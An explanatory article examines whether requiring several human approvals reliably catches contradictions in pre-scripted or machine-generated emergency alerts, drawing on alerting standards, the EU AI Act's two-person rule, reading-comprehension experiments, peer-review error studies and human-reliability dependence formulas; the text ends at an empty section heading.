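# Do multiple human approvals catch contradictions in automated messages?

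## What layered sign-off is and what it is asked to catch

Layered sign-off is a rule that two or more people must approve an output before an organisation releases it. Banks apply such rules to large payments, hospitals to some high-risk medicines, and emergency agencies to public warnings. The approvers are the people whose consent the rule requires, as distinct from the person or machine that wrote the draft. Organisations want approvers to provide authority, since a senior person takes responsibility for the release, and protection against error, since a second reader may notice what the first one missed.

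That protection matters most when nobody wrote the message for the occasion. A pre-scripted message is written in advance and stored as a template. A machine-generated message gets its wording or settings from software, which today includes AI language models. In either case, an approver may be the first person to read the finished text carefully. The approver should notice any inconsistency, meaning a conflict between two parts of an output or between the output and its settings or source. The plainest case is an order to stay indoors followed by an order to leave.

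### From draft to release

Public alerts show the whole path of such a message. Suppose a county emergency office has to warn people about a flash flood.

The draft comes from a template. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasters and phone companies in the United States, has a set of templates for the most common and most urgent alerts. According to its Federal Register notice (2025), each written template has blanks for the name of the sending agency, the location, the time and an optional web address. The set covers English, the thirteen next most common languages in the country, and American Sign Language. The sign-language versions have no blanks, and phones must show the filled-in English text alongside every version. Software can also fill the blanks using data from a river gauge, or a language model can write the whole text. *Would you trust an emergency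 alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) discusses how chatbots could help write warnings.

A duty officer then edits the draft, chooses the settings and marks the area on a map. The draft next goes to the approvers, either in sequence or in parallel. In sequence, the first approver passes the draft to the second, who usually knows that a colleague has already accepted it. In parallel, both receive the same draft at once and answer separately. If the two approvals take *t*₁ and *t*₂ minutes, the whole process takes *t*₁ + *t*₂ minutes in sequence, but only the longer of the two times in parallel.

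Corrections cause trouble in both sequential and parallel approval. In a sequence, the second approver can change a sentence that the first had accepted, and unless the draft goes back, the first approver has not approved the final text. Parallel approvers can return different corrections, which somebody must merge into a version that neither approver has read. Parallel approval allows independent checks, in which neither approver knows the other's answer, but it does not guarantee them, because the approvers can talk to each other.

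Once the last approver consents, software transmits the message. In the United States it passes through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), a network run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General, 2018) reports that IPAWS authenticates and delivers messages, but FEMA's staff cannot tell whether a message is a mistake. If a county meant to warn of a flash flood and chose a severe thunderstorm warning instead, only the county would know. Nobody who handles the message after that can make up for a poor check inside the sending agency.

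An approver may also agree to a decision without checking the text of the message. A police chief who answers "yes, tell those streets to shelter" over the phone has approved an action, but may never see the sentence that reaches the public. Rules that count approvals do not always distinguish between approving the action and approving the wording. Denver7's *Denver announces changes to city-wide alert system after series of blunders* describes a rule requiring at least three approvals for a localised phone alert. As described, the rule names an office that must authorise the alert but does not specify who must read the wording. In Central Texas, local agencies can send alerts through a shared system without checking with anyone else, so there may be no second agency involved. KUT News' *Austin Police commit to making emergency alerts clearer after confusing, 'spammy' texts* (2026) quotes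 a regional official there: "We don't look over the shoulder of the police executives."

### A two-person rule in European law

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires layered sign-off for a narrow purpose, remote biometric identification, in which software compares a person's physical features, such as a face on camera, with a database. The organisation using the system may not act or make a decision based on a match unless at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. These fields probably account for much of the technology's use.

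The European Union's *Recital 73* gives the reason for the rule as the serious consequences of a wrong match for the person concerned. To keep the burden light, it says that the two people may come from one organisation, that one of them may be the system's operator, and that it could be enough for the system's logs to record their separate verifications automatically. Neither the article nor the recital requires anyone to keep the first person's answer from the second, so "separately" does not require a strictly independent check. A log with two names and two times proves that two people confirmed a match, but not how closely either of them looked. Article 14 does require providers to equip overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

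The rule does not yet apply because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Article 14 will apply to the group that includes remote biometric identification from 2 December 2027, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same date. Systems already on the market by then come under the rule only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

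### What a public alert consists of

Wireless Emergency Alerts are short, text-like warnings that appear on mobile phones in a chosen area of the United States, with a special sound and vibration. Officials have used the system nearly 96,000 times since 2012, according to the FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA)*. The alerts use the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), an open format for all kinds of warnings. The standards body OASIS set out the format in *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010).

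A CAP message is a structured record, and readable sentences fill only part of it. The fields that matter most to an approver are these:

- Status, with five possible values: Actual, Exercise, System, Test and Draft. "Test" tells every recipient to disregard the message.
- Message type, which marks a first alert, an update or a cancellation. A separate field can refer to earlier messages.
- The event, with an optional code, and an optional response type such as Shelter, Evacuate or AllClear.
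- Times: when the sender issued the message, when it takes effect, when the event should begin and when the message expires.
- Area, preferably as a polygon or circle on a map.
- Free text: a headline, a description of the hazard and an instruction.

Machines act on a message's codes and people act on its text, so the same message can lead them to act differently. A format check can confirm that the status field holds one of its five permitted values, but not that a text beginning "This is an exercise" should have the value Exercise. DHS OIG found that FEMA approved vendors of alerting software after asking only for proof that their products could write and send a properly formatted message.

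In CAP the expiry time is optional, and if the sender leaves it out, each receiving system may set its own policy on when the warning ends. A text that reads "until 6 p.m." could then stay on one display for an hour and on another all night. In the United States, the regulation in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 47* requires every phone alert except national alerts to include an expiry time, an event type, an area, a recommended action and a sending agency.

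The format allows messages with no human author. In one of the scenarios that guided its design, sensors along a beach each produce a CAP message when the sea triggers them. Without human approval, the sirens sound once the combined readings indicate a tsunami, and another component sends a summary to regional and national networks. Layered sign-off adds people to a process that can run without them, so its benefits have to justify the minutes it adds.

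### Four kinds of inconsistency

The kinds differ in what an approver must have in view to notice them. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Where the conflict lies | Example | What the approver must see |
|---|---|---|
| Within the text | "Stay indoors. Leave now by Route 9." | The text |
| Between text and settings | The text opens "This is an exercise"; the status is Actual. | The text and the settings |
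| Between message and source facts | The river forecast puts the peak at 6 p.m.; the alert gives 6 a.m. | The message and the forecast |
| Between what the screen displays and what the software sends | The screen shows "Boil water before drinking"; phones receive an old text, "Tap water is safe". | The message as phones will receive it |

An approver may need information from outside a message to see that its instructions conflict. In another CAP design scenario, the commander at an industrial fire orders people within half a mile to evacuate and people in a downwind zone to shelter. Both orders can be right because they address different places, and OASIS provides separate blocks of the record for different groups of recipients. But the shelter zone runs several miles downwind and half a mile upwind of the fire. Read literally, it overlaps the evacuation zone, so the households nearest the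 fire would receive both orders, and an approver would need the map to see the overlap.

Real cases are often hard to classify as one kind because the public record rarely shows what the staff saw. Monterey Park, California, meant to send a test message but sent a live one. If the text still labelled it a test, the text contradicted the message's live status, but DHS OIG does not give the wording. The state of Georgia meant to warn of a winter storm, but the public received a confusing message that referred to a civil emergency. Staff may have chosen the wrong event, which any careful reader could have noticed, or the software may have assembled the text after the last person checked the message.

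A message may contradict an earlier message. KUT News reported that in May 2026, more than 1,300 North Austin residents received an alert to "evacuate immediately" and, about an hour later, another lifting a "shelter in place" order. The second alert contains no conflict on its own, so an approver could catch the contradiction only if they also had the first alert at hand.

Conflicts between what the screen displays and what the system transmits are the hardest for approvers to catch. They are hidden faults, which don't appear in what the approver sees, so more approvers at the same screen will not find them however carefully they read. In 2018 a representative of Pennsylvania's emergency agency told federal officials that its software did not let users preview the actual message. FEMA had only recommended a preview function to vendors. After the inspection, FEMA agreed to write the function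 into its agreements with alerting agencies, with a target date of October 2019.

A preview may still show only one of several versions of a message. According to the National Weather Service, the first version of Wireless Emergency Alerts is limited to 90 characters and its successor to 360, so an older phone can display at most a quarter of the longer text. An approver who reads only the long version has not read the one older phones will show.

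### What "reliably" means

The detection rate, the share of faulty messages that a check stops, measures how reliably approvals catch contradictions. Suppose an agency prepares 1,000 messages, 20 of which contain a contradiction, and its approvers stop 16 of the 20. The detection rate is 80 per cent, and the other four are misses. The share of released messages that are sound is a poor substitute, because it would have been 98 per cent even if the approvers had approved every message unread.

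An approver who rejects every message has a perfect detection rate, so the rate has to be reported with the share of sound messages that the check wrongly stops. If the same approvers also hold back 5 per cent of the 980 sound messages, they make 49 false stops and 16 real catches, and about three out of four objections are mistaken. Staff who see that record may start to overrule objections.

Layered sign-off also delays messages, and how much the delay matters depends on the hazard. FEMA originally designed IPAWS so that the President could warn the country within ten minutes of a national emergency. Two consecutive five-minute approvals would use all of that time. CAP's urgency codes separate events that call for immediate action from those that call for action within the next hour, and a review that is harmless when people have an hour to act may be useless when they must act immediately.

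The detection rate for contradictions also excludes messages that are consistent but false. The alert sent to phones in Hawaii in January 2018, for example, was internally consistent, but the missile it warned of did not exist. To catch such an error, an approver needs information from outside the message, perhaps from a call to the military, a second gauge or an officer at the scene. An approver looking for contradictions only has to compare the message, its settings and its source. Agreement among the three proves little if the source is wrong, since a broken gauge can produce a consistent flood warning.

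Agencies seldom have the figures needed to calculate such a rate. When DHS OIG inspected FEMA, the agency did not officially track mistaken alerts and typically learned of one only when the sender asked for help correcting it. Records of that kind show some of the misses but not how many faults approvers stopped. An experimenter who plants a known number of contradictions in a text can count both the misses and the catches.

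## How often one reader notices a contradiction

Psychologists have planted contradictions in texts since the 1970s, mostly to study reading comprehension. In the experiment closest to an approver's task, students searching for contradictions missed 11 to 62 per cent of them, depending on the length of the text and the wording of the conflicting sentence. Journal reviewers, despite their expertise, overlooked about two-thirds of the major errors that researchers had planted in medical papers.

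### How a reader can take in both statements and miss the conflict

Readers build a single account of the situation a text describes, which psychologists call a situation model, and fit each new sentence into it. They should revise this model when a later sentence conflicts with it, but Richter and Singer (2017) note that readers often don't.

In the construction phase of psychologist Walter Kintsch's construction-integration model, a sentence calls up many ideas, including some that do not fit the rest of the text. In the integration phase, ideas that support one another grow stronger and ideas that conflict with most of the others fade. Integration usually helps because it settles the meaning of an ambiguous word without conscious effort, but it can also suppress one half of a contradiction.

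Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, gave people brief paragraphs containing contradictory statements, and many readers missed the contradiction. In a later recall test, those readers often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither, or explained the conflict away. Someone who reads "Stay indoors. Leave now by Route 9" may remember only the order to leave. Another reader may take it to mean "stay indoors until your car is ready", adding a condition that nobody wrote. Otero and Kintsch simulated these failures by assuming that readers believed too strongly in their overall interpretation of the text or in what they thought beforehand. An approver who has just agreed to an evacuation over the phone starts reading with the belief that the message tells people to leave.

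To notice a contradiction, a reader has to hold both statements in mind and compare them. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* treats each step as a possible point of failure in schoolchildren. In *Text validation*, readers seemed to fail at the comparison. When they judged whether sentences were consistent with a text, they overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies. When the experimenters turned the same sentences into explicit questions, readers were about as accurate on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. They had apparently taken in the necessary facts but did not use them until asked.

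### Contradictions in short texts

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982, *The illusion of knowing*) told 94 psychology students that the texts they were about to read could contain contradictions, and asked them to search for these. An experimenter first read out a practice text and explained its two contradictions. Each student then read three texts at their own pace, two of which contained a contradiction. A detection counted only if the student wrote down the numbers of the two conflicting sentences and explained the conflict.

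The conflicting sentences were always the last two in the text. In a passage about voters, one sentence described how their preferences often fluctuated, and the next explained "this stability". Half of the students read texts of one paragraph, and the other half read the same paragraph after two introductory ones. The experimenters also varied whether the last sentence treated the conflicting point as already established ("this stability") or presented it as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions").

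Each row of the table covers 47 students. The last column shows how many students missed the contradiction but rated their understanding of the text 3 or 4 on a four-point scale.

| Length of text | Conflicting point presented as | Missed | Miss rate | Missed with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Already established | 5 | 11% | 3 |
| One paragraph | New | 15 | 32% | 7 |
| Three paragraphs | Already established | 17 | 36% | 11 |
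| Three paragraphs | New | 29 | 62% | 24 |

The paper says that students failed to detect "up to 51%" of the contradictions, but that figure includes only the confident misses.

Glenberg and colleagues explain the effect of wording by what readers do with a phrase such as "this stability". Readers look back for what the phrase refers to, so the contradiction is obvious if the earlier text says the opposite. When a sentence presents a new conclusion, readers add it to what they have already read without looking back. If the same holds for public alerts, "the evacuation order remains in force" should prompt an approver to look for an evacuation order, while "residents should therefore leave" may not.

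The introductory paragraphs probably made contradictions harder to notice because they gave readers more ways to connect the last sentence to the text, and only some of those connections exposed the conflict. In the one-paragraph texts, students missed 20 of 94 contradictions, or 21 per cent. A phone alert of 360 characters is shorter still, so approvers might catch more of the conflicts within its text. This reasoning doesn't apply to conflicts between the text and the settings or map, because the approver has no neighbouring sentence to compare.

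A reader's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have found a contradiction. Students rated their understanding highly in 80 per cent of cases where they found the contradiction and 68 per cent of cases where they missed it. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until something interrupts them, such as an unfamiliar technical term. A contradiction in plain, fluent sentences may never do so. An approver's statement that a message is perfectly clear is therefore only weak evidence that the message is consistent.

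The misses seem to have been spread across the students rather than concentrated among a few careless ones. If some students had read carefully and others had skimmed, most would have made either no confident misses or two. Among those who read three paragraphs, 18 made none, 23 made one and 6 made two, almost exactly what chance would produce if all were equally prone to them. With only two contradictions per student, the test could not have detected small differences between readers. Still, the result gives an agency little reason to think that replacing a few careless approvers would solve the problem.

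The students also reported contradictions in sound texts, 17 per cent of the time for one paragraph and 30 per cent for three. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages with 20 contradictions, approvers who matched the students' one-paragraph results would again catch about 16 of the 20, but they would also stop about 167 sound messages, or about ten for every catch. The students were told to search for contradictions, so real approvers would probably object less often and might then catch fewer.

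Readers can miss far more contradictions when nobody tells them to look. In two earlier studies, Glenberg and colleagues gave readers a 1,600-word introduction to a problem in the psychology of vision. A late passage contradicted something that the earlier text implied, yet 92 per cent of readers in one study and 95 per cent in the other were confident that they understood that passage. In interviews after the second study, nobody reported having noticed the contradiction and kept quiet about it. But these readers had to work out the implication, and many were unsure of the earlier passages. Approvers mostly face plainer conflicts, so the experiment with adjacent sentences is a better guide to their work.

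### The Moses illusion

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first documented this error in 1981, and psychologists call it the Moses illusion. The question conflicts with a fact in the reader's memory, not with itself, so the illusion is relevant to messages that conflict with their source when the approver already knows the source facts.

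Büttner's *Moses and the Ark* (2002) tabulates two decades of such experiments. Erickson and Mattson first showed people questions on a computer at five-second intervals, four of them with a wrong name or term. People missed the error 52.3 per cent of the time. A separate check tested whether they knew the right answer. The miss rate was lower in print, at 35.8 per cent for questions and 26.5 per cent for statements that people judged true or false.

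Büttner presented the same content as questions and as statements, and also found that people missed more distortions in the questions. One likely reason is that working out an answer competes with checking the wording. In an experiment by Kamas, Reder and Ayers, people who only had to watch for distorted questions responded correctly 62 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for people who also had to answer the questions. An approver usually has a second task too, deciding whether to send the warning at all.

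In experiments by Reder and Kusbit, people were slower and less accurate when they had to catch wrong words in questions than when they had to ignore them and answer the intended question. If people were just being polite about a slip of the tongue, they would have found it easy to point out the wrong word when asked. Studying the correct facts shortly beforehand did little to help people catch the wrong words.

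Readers tend to miss a wrong word when it is similar to the right one. *The Moses illusion* describes a leading explanation, in which people first compare the wording roughly with what they know and inspect it closely only if the mismatch is large enough. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so readers often don't notice that the question about the ark names Moses. The illusion disappears if the question names Nixon. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul, people missed 29 per cent of closely related substitutions and 16 per cent of more distant ones. Similarly, an approver should notice an alert for the wrong kind of disaster more easily than one that names the neighbouring county.

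People's expectations about a situation also affect whether they notice a contradiction. Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of an accident should be buried. When the accident was a plane crash, between 26 and 46 per cent noticed that survivors should not be buried, depending on the wording. When it was a bicycle crash, between 73 and 93 per cent noticed, presumably because people associate burials with plane crashes. Only 23 per cent objected when asked where to bury "the surviving dead", even though the contradiction is entirely in two neighbouring words. Similarly, an approver could miss that an instruction to boil water contradicts the facts of a particular flood, because people associate that instruction with floods.

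Several changes reduced the number of misses:

- Placing the wrong name in a prominent position, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark", reduced misses from 34.1 to 9.2 per cent in a study by Brédart and Modolo.
- Underlining and capitalising the wrong word reduced misses from 31.7 to 13.5 per cent in a study by Brédart and Docquier.
- Instructions that stressed accuracy gave 18.3 per cent misses, against 32.9 per cent for instructions that balanced accuracy with speed, in a study by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans.

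Part of the benefit of emphasis may be illusory, because Kamas and colleagues found that capital letters also made people more inclined to object to correct questions. Highlighting also requires the screen's designer to know in advance which words are likely to be wrong. This is possible for the blanks in a template, but much harder for text that a language model has written from scratch.

Extra time alone may not help either. In *Slowing presentation speed increases illusions of knowledge*, people read stories containing factual errors and later took a general knowledge test. They repeated more of the errors when the stories had appeared more slowly, and fewer when they had to mark whether each sentence contained an error. The test measured what people later believed rather than what they noticed while reading, and the errors were false facts, not contradictions. Even so, an agency cannot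 assume that a longer review is more careful unless the approver has a specific task to do in that time.

### Expert readers

Journal reviewers know their field and can spend far longer on a text than someone approving an urgent alert. In one trial included in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of trials at medical journals, reviewers without special training took an average of 108.5 minutes per manuscript.

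Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal a fictitious drug-trial report with ten major and thirteen minor errors. Of the 203 reviewers who returned an assessment, 68 per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. This error is the most like a contradiction of all those planted in peer review, because a reader can find it by comparing two parts of the same document.

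Schroter and colleagues (2008) ran a larger test at the *British Medical Journal*, adding nine major and five minor errors to each of three reports of randomised trials. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers were invited. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 of them assessed each paper and found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, or 29 to 33 per cent.

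Most of these errors were faults in method, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. Reviewers find such faults by knowing how a trial should be run, not by noticing that two sentences disagree, so the detection rate for plain contradictions could be higher or lower. The measured rate may also understate how many errors the reviewers noticed, since someone who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the rest. But this cannot explain most of the unreported errors, because the reviewers who did not recommend rejection reported even fewer.

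*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of real manuscripts with a similar result. Reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. Most of the deficiencies were omissions, which a reader can notice only by knowing what should be there.

In a survey cited by *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, 68 per cent of reviewers thought training would help. Schroter and colleagues gave some reviewers a workshop or a self-teaching package between papers, but the training had only a small effect on the number of errors they found. The meta-analysis pooled four trials with 616 reviewers, covering workshops, mentoring and feedback from editors, and found no effect on the quality of reviews. Its evidence is weak because the trials' results differed, many participants dropped out, and the margin of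 error was wide enough to include some benefit. The trials also measured the quality of the whole review, so training in one narrow task, such as comparing a message's text with its settings, might work better.

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict higher ratings. Editors' ratings don't measure how many errors a reviewer caught, but the result gives an agency reason to be cautious about assuming that a senior approver is a better reader.

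### Individuals and groups with spreadsheets

Checking a spreadsheet resembles checking an automated message because a number can look reasonable even when the formula behind it is wrong. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, which they inspected first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63 per cent of the errors and groups 83 per cent. The errors were of several kinds, so these rates are for errors in general, not contradictions specifically.

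The groups' advantage of 20 percentage points could come entirely from pooling the errors each member found alone, without discussion uncovering anything new. If three people each independently find 63 per cent of the errors, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 5 per cent. Their combined list would therefore contain about 95 per cent of the errors, 32 points more than one person's list.

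The groups fell 12 points short of that figure. Some errors were probably hard for everyone and missing from all three lists. Groups may also have rejected errors that a member had correctly found. The members still had a chance to find different errors because each had first checked the spreadsheet alone. An approver who only looks over a colleague's marked-up draft does not have that chance.

### When faults are rare

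Experimenters plant faults far more often than an approver normally encounters them. Two of every three texts in the experiment by Glenberg and colleagues contained a contradiction, and every manuscript in the two peer-review studies contained errors. An approver may read dozens of sound messages before reaching a faulty one.

People can miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, a task similar to screening baggage by X-ray. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. They also gave up on each picture more quickly when tools were rare.

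Approvers could easily fall into the same habit. They too must decide when to stop looking, and after weeks of error-free messages, a quick glance will almost always have been enough. The evidence that readers need constant reminders to watch for errors in stories also supports this.

The size of the effect is much harder to apply to approvers. A baggage screener can miss an object by never looking at the spot where it is. A reader may look at every word of an alert and still miss a contradiction, because it lies between two statements that each look normal. An alert is also short enough to read to the end, whereas a searcher can stop with much of a picture unexamined. But an approver who skims a familiar template may skip the one line that has changed, which is much closer to the searcher's mistake. Rarity is a good reason to expect approvers to miss more contradictions than students who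 knew that contradictions were likely, but how many more can't be estimated from Wolfe and colleagues' figures. Measuring it would take a reading experiment in which only one message in fifty or a hundred contains a contradiction.

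## What further approvals can add in theory

Suppose one approver misses 40 per cent of contradictions. Adding a second and a third could cut the misses to about 6 per cent if the three miss contradictions independently, or leave them at 40 per cent if they all miss the same ones. The approver rates in this and the following calculations are illustrative. The 40 per cent lies within the range that Glenberg and colleagues measured in students, but nobody has measured the miss rate in an alerting office.

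### Independent readers

Under layered sign-off, one objection is normally enough to hold a message back, so a contradiction gets through only if every approver misses it. Suppose 100 faulty messages reach three approvers who each miss 40 per cent. The first misses 40 of them. If the second misses the same proportion of those 40, 16 remain, and the third misses 40 per cent of the 16, or 6.4. The joint miss rate *m* is therefore the product of the individual miss rates:

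*m* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ × *N*₃ = 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

Engineers use the same rule to decide how many spare parts a machine needs. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey) gives the example of a component that fails one time in ten. If failures are independent, two such components fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand.

The product is too low if a senior officer can overrule an objection. It is also too low if the second approver catches a smaller share of the 40 faults the first one missed than of faults in general, which is quite likely because the first approver has already removed the easy ones.

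Extra approvers also stop more sound messages. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages with 20 contradictions and a 5 per cent rate of false stops, one approver catches 12 contradictions and makes 49 false stops. Three independent approvers catch about 19 and make about 140 false stops, because an objection from any one of them stops a message. The two extra approvers therefore add about 7 catches and 91 false stops.

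### Readers who miss the same faults

Dependence is the degree to which one checker's miss makes the next checker's miss more likely. The best-known formulas for it come from the nuclear industry, where analysts estimate how often operators will fail at a series of tasks. Guttmann and Swain (1983), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, defined five levels of dependence. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, reprint the five formulas with the handbook's own equation numbers and show that all five are versions of one expression:

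chance of a miss after a miss = *a* + (1 − *a*)*N*

*N* is the next checker's own miss rate, and *a* is the degree of dependence. One interpretation is that the next checker automatically repeats the previous miss in a share *a* of cases and reads the message afresh in the rest. The table applies the expression to approvers who each miss 40 per cent of contradictions.

| Dependence | *a* | Chance of a miss after a miss | With *N* = 40% | Two readers jointly miss | Three readers jointly miss |
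|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *N* | 40% | 16% | 6.4% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 43% | 17.2% | 7.4% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 48.6% | 19.4% | 9.4% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + *N*)/2 | 70% | 28% | 19.6% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

At high dependence, for example, if the first approver misses 40 per cent of the faults, the second misses 70 per cent of those, and the third misses 70 per cent of the faults that the first two missed, then 19.6 per cent of the faults get past all three (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7). This assumes that the third approver depends on the second as much as the second depends on the first.

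The levels are unevenly spaced. Moving from moderate to high dependence doubles the joint miss rate for three readers, so an analyst's choice between the two matters a great deal. According to Yang and Park, analysts choose a level by judging how close two tasks are in function, location and time. Two approvers who read the same draft on the same screen within five minutes of each other would score high on all three.

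Dependence also limits what a very careful reader can add. At high dependence, an approver who misses only 1 per cent of contradictions when working alone would miss 50.5 per cent of those a colleague had missed. An agency that hires a better second reader may gain little unless it also reduces dependence.

#### Dependence without contact

Approvers can depend on each other in this statistical sense without ever communicating. Suppose half of the 100 faults are easy and each approver misses 10 per cent of them, while the other half are hard and each approver misses 70 per cent. The average miss rate is still 40 per cent. The first approver misses 5 easy faults and 35 hard ones. The second, working separately, misses 10 per cent of those 5 and 70 per cent of those 35, which leaves 25 faults instead of the 16 that the simple product predicts. After the third approver, about 17 remain, nearly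 three times the predicted 6.4.

Real texts differ in difficulty. In the experiment by Glenberg and colleagues, the miss rate averaged 35 per cent across four combinations of length and wording. Cubing that average predicts that three independent readers would all miss 4.3 per cent of contradictions. Cubing the rate for each combination and then averaging the results gives 7.9 per cent. Even this may be too low, because contradictions of the same type can also differ in difficulty.

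Panko's spreadsheet experiment gives a rough test of the formulas. Individuals missed 37 per cent of the errors, and groups of three missed 17 per cent. From the individual rate, the high-dependence formula predicts that three people would jointly miss 17.4 per cent, while the moderate formula predicts 7.8 per cent. The close match with the high-dependence formula could be a coincidence, since the groups also discussed their findings, but high dependence is the better starting assumption for people who inspect the same document in the same way.

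#### Where the numbers came from

Guttmann and Swain gave no documented basis for the values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2, and they recommended that later researchers revise them as data became available. Yang and Park report that analysts have nevertheless used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades.

Their own preliminary study estimates *a* from trials in which student operators raised the power of a simulated nuclear reactor. It uses the formula *a* = (*c* − *N*)/(1 − *N*), where *c* is the share of first failures that were followed by a second failure. In one pair of steps, the first step failed in 5 of 15 trials and both steps failed in 1, so *c* was 20 per cent. If *N* is assumed to be 0.1 per cent, *a* is 19.9 per cent.

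Yang and Park list eight pairs of steps, with estimates of *a* from 20 to 100 per cent, all above the value for moderate dependence. The estimates are shaky because each rests on only one or two joint failures in 12 to 16 trials. The list also includes no pair without a joint failure, which would have given an estimate of zero. The study concerns consecutive actions by an operator running a plant, not a second person checking a first person's work. It is better evidence that dependence varies widely than that any particular value applies to approvers.

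One of its results may still be relevant to the design of an approval screen. Dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions took place in different areas of the display, so an approver who sees the draft laid out differently might be less likely to repeat a colleague's miss. However, dependence was about 28 points higher when the two actions required different kinds of mental work, perhaps because the operator was diagnosing a problem and then acting on the diagnosis. Giving two people different jobs may therefore not be enough to make their errors independent.

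In 2021, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a newer model based on how failure at one task changes the context of the next, rather than on features the two tasks have in common, as in older models. When one approver misses an error, the context changes for the next approver because the faulty draft now carries a colleague's approval.

All five formulas put the joint miss rate at or above the rate expected if the approvers erred independently, but it could also be lower. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) describes negative dependence, in which an error makes a later success more likely. Two approvers who each miss 40 per cent of faults could in principle catch every fault between them, if they never missed the same one. An agency might get closer to this by asking one approver to compare the text with the settings and the other to compare it with the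 source. But each would have to do their comparison properly, because nobody else would repeat it.

### Faults that approvers never see

The formulas so far assume that each approver has a chance of noticing each fault. Hidden faults, such as the mistargeting of a Los Angeles evacuation alert in January 2025, give them none. If a share *u* of faults is hidden, approvers miss all of those, and they miss a share *m* of the visible remainder:

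overall joint miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*)*m*

If 20 of the 100 faults are hidden, three independent approvers miss all 20 and 6.4 per cent of the other 80, or about 5, for an overall miss rate of about 25 per cent. The rate rises to 27.5 per cent with moderate dependence between approvers, 35.7 per cent with high dependence, and 52 per cent with complete dependence, the same as for a single approver.

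In this example, adding approvers to the first three cannot bring the rate below 20 per cent, however many are added. A better preview that showed the three approvers half of the hidden faults would bring it down to 15.8 per cent, if those faults were as easy to notice as the rest.

Hidden faults can also make a team look better than it is. An agency that tests its approvers with contradictions planted in the text measures only *m*, which excludes hidden faults. If it reports 6.4 per cent as the overall miss rate, that figure is too low by a factor of four.

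### How extra people could lower reliability

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Redundancy means having more people or parts than a task needs, so that one can make up for another's failure.

Sagan described three ways redundancy can go wrong. A common-mode error is a fault that makes all the components fail at once. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but each added engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps the attackers. Social shirking, which psychologists usually call social loafing, occurs when people make less effort because they believe others will do the job. Overcompensation occurs when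 people take greater risks because they feel better protected.

For approvals, the closest equivalent to the engine fire is an approver's own edit. In the example of 1,000 messages, a third independent reader reduces the number of contradictions that get through from 3.2 to 1.3. That gain would disappear if the reader's corrections introduced new contradictions into two sound messages and nobody checked the final text. Overcompensation would occur if the drafter became careless because they expected the approvers to fix mistakes. More faults would then reach the approvers, while each approver's miss rate stayed the same.

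Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the logic of these mechanisms in a computer simulation and found support for two of them. In the model, managers hired more guards whenever security seemed too low, but their capacity to supervise the guards stayed fixed. Security improved at first but declined before reaching the desired level, because infiltration became more likely as supervision was spread over more guards. Social shirking made the system less efficient and worsened the effect of infiltration. Overcompensation did not cause a reversal by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltration. The result depends heavily on the fixed capacity for supervision, so the simulation shows that a reversal is possible, not that it is common.

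#### Sagan's calculation

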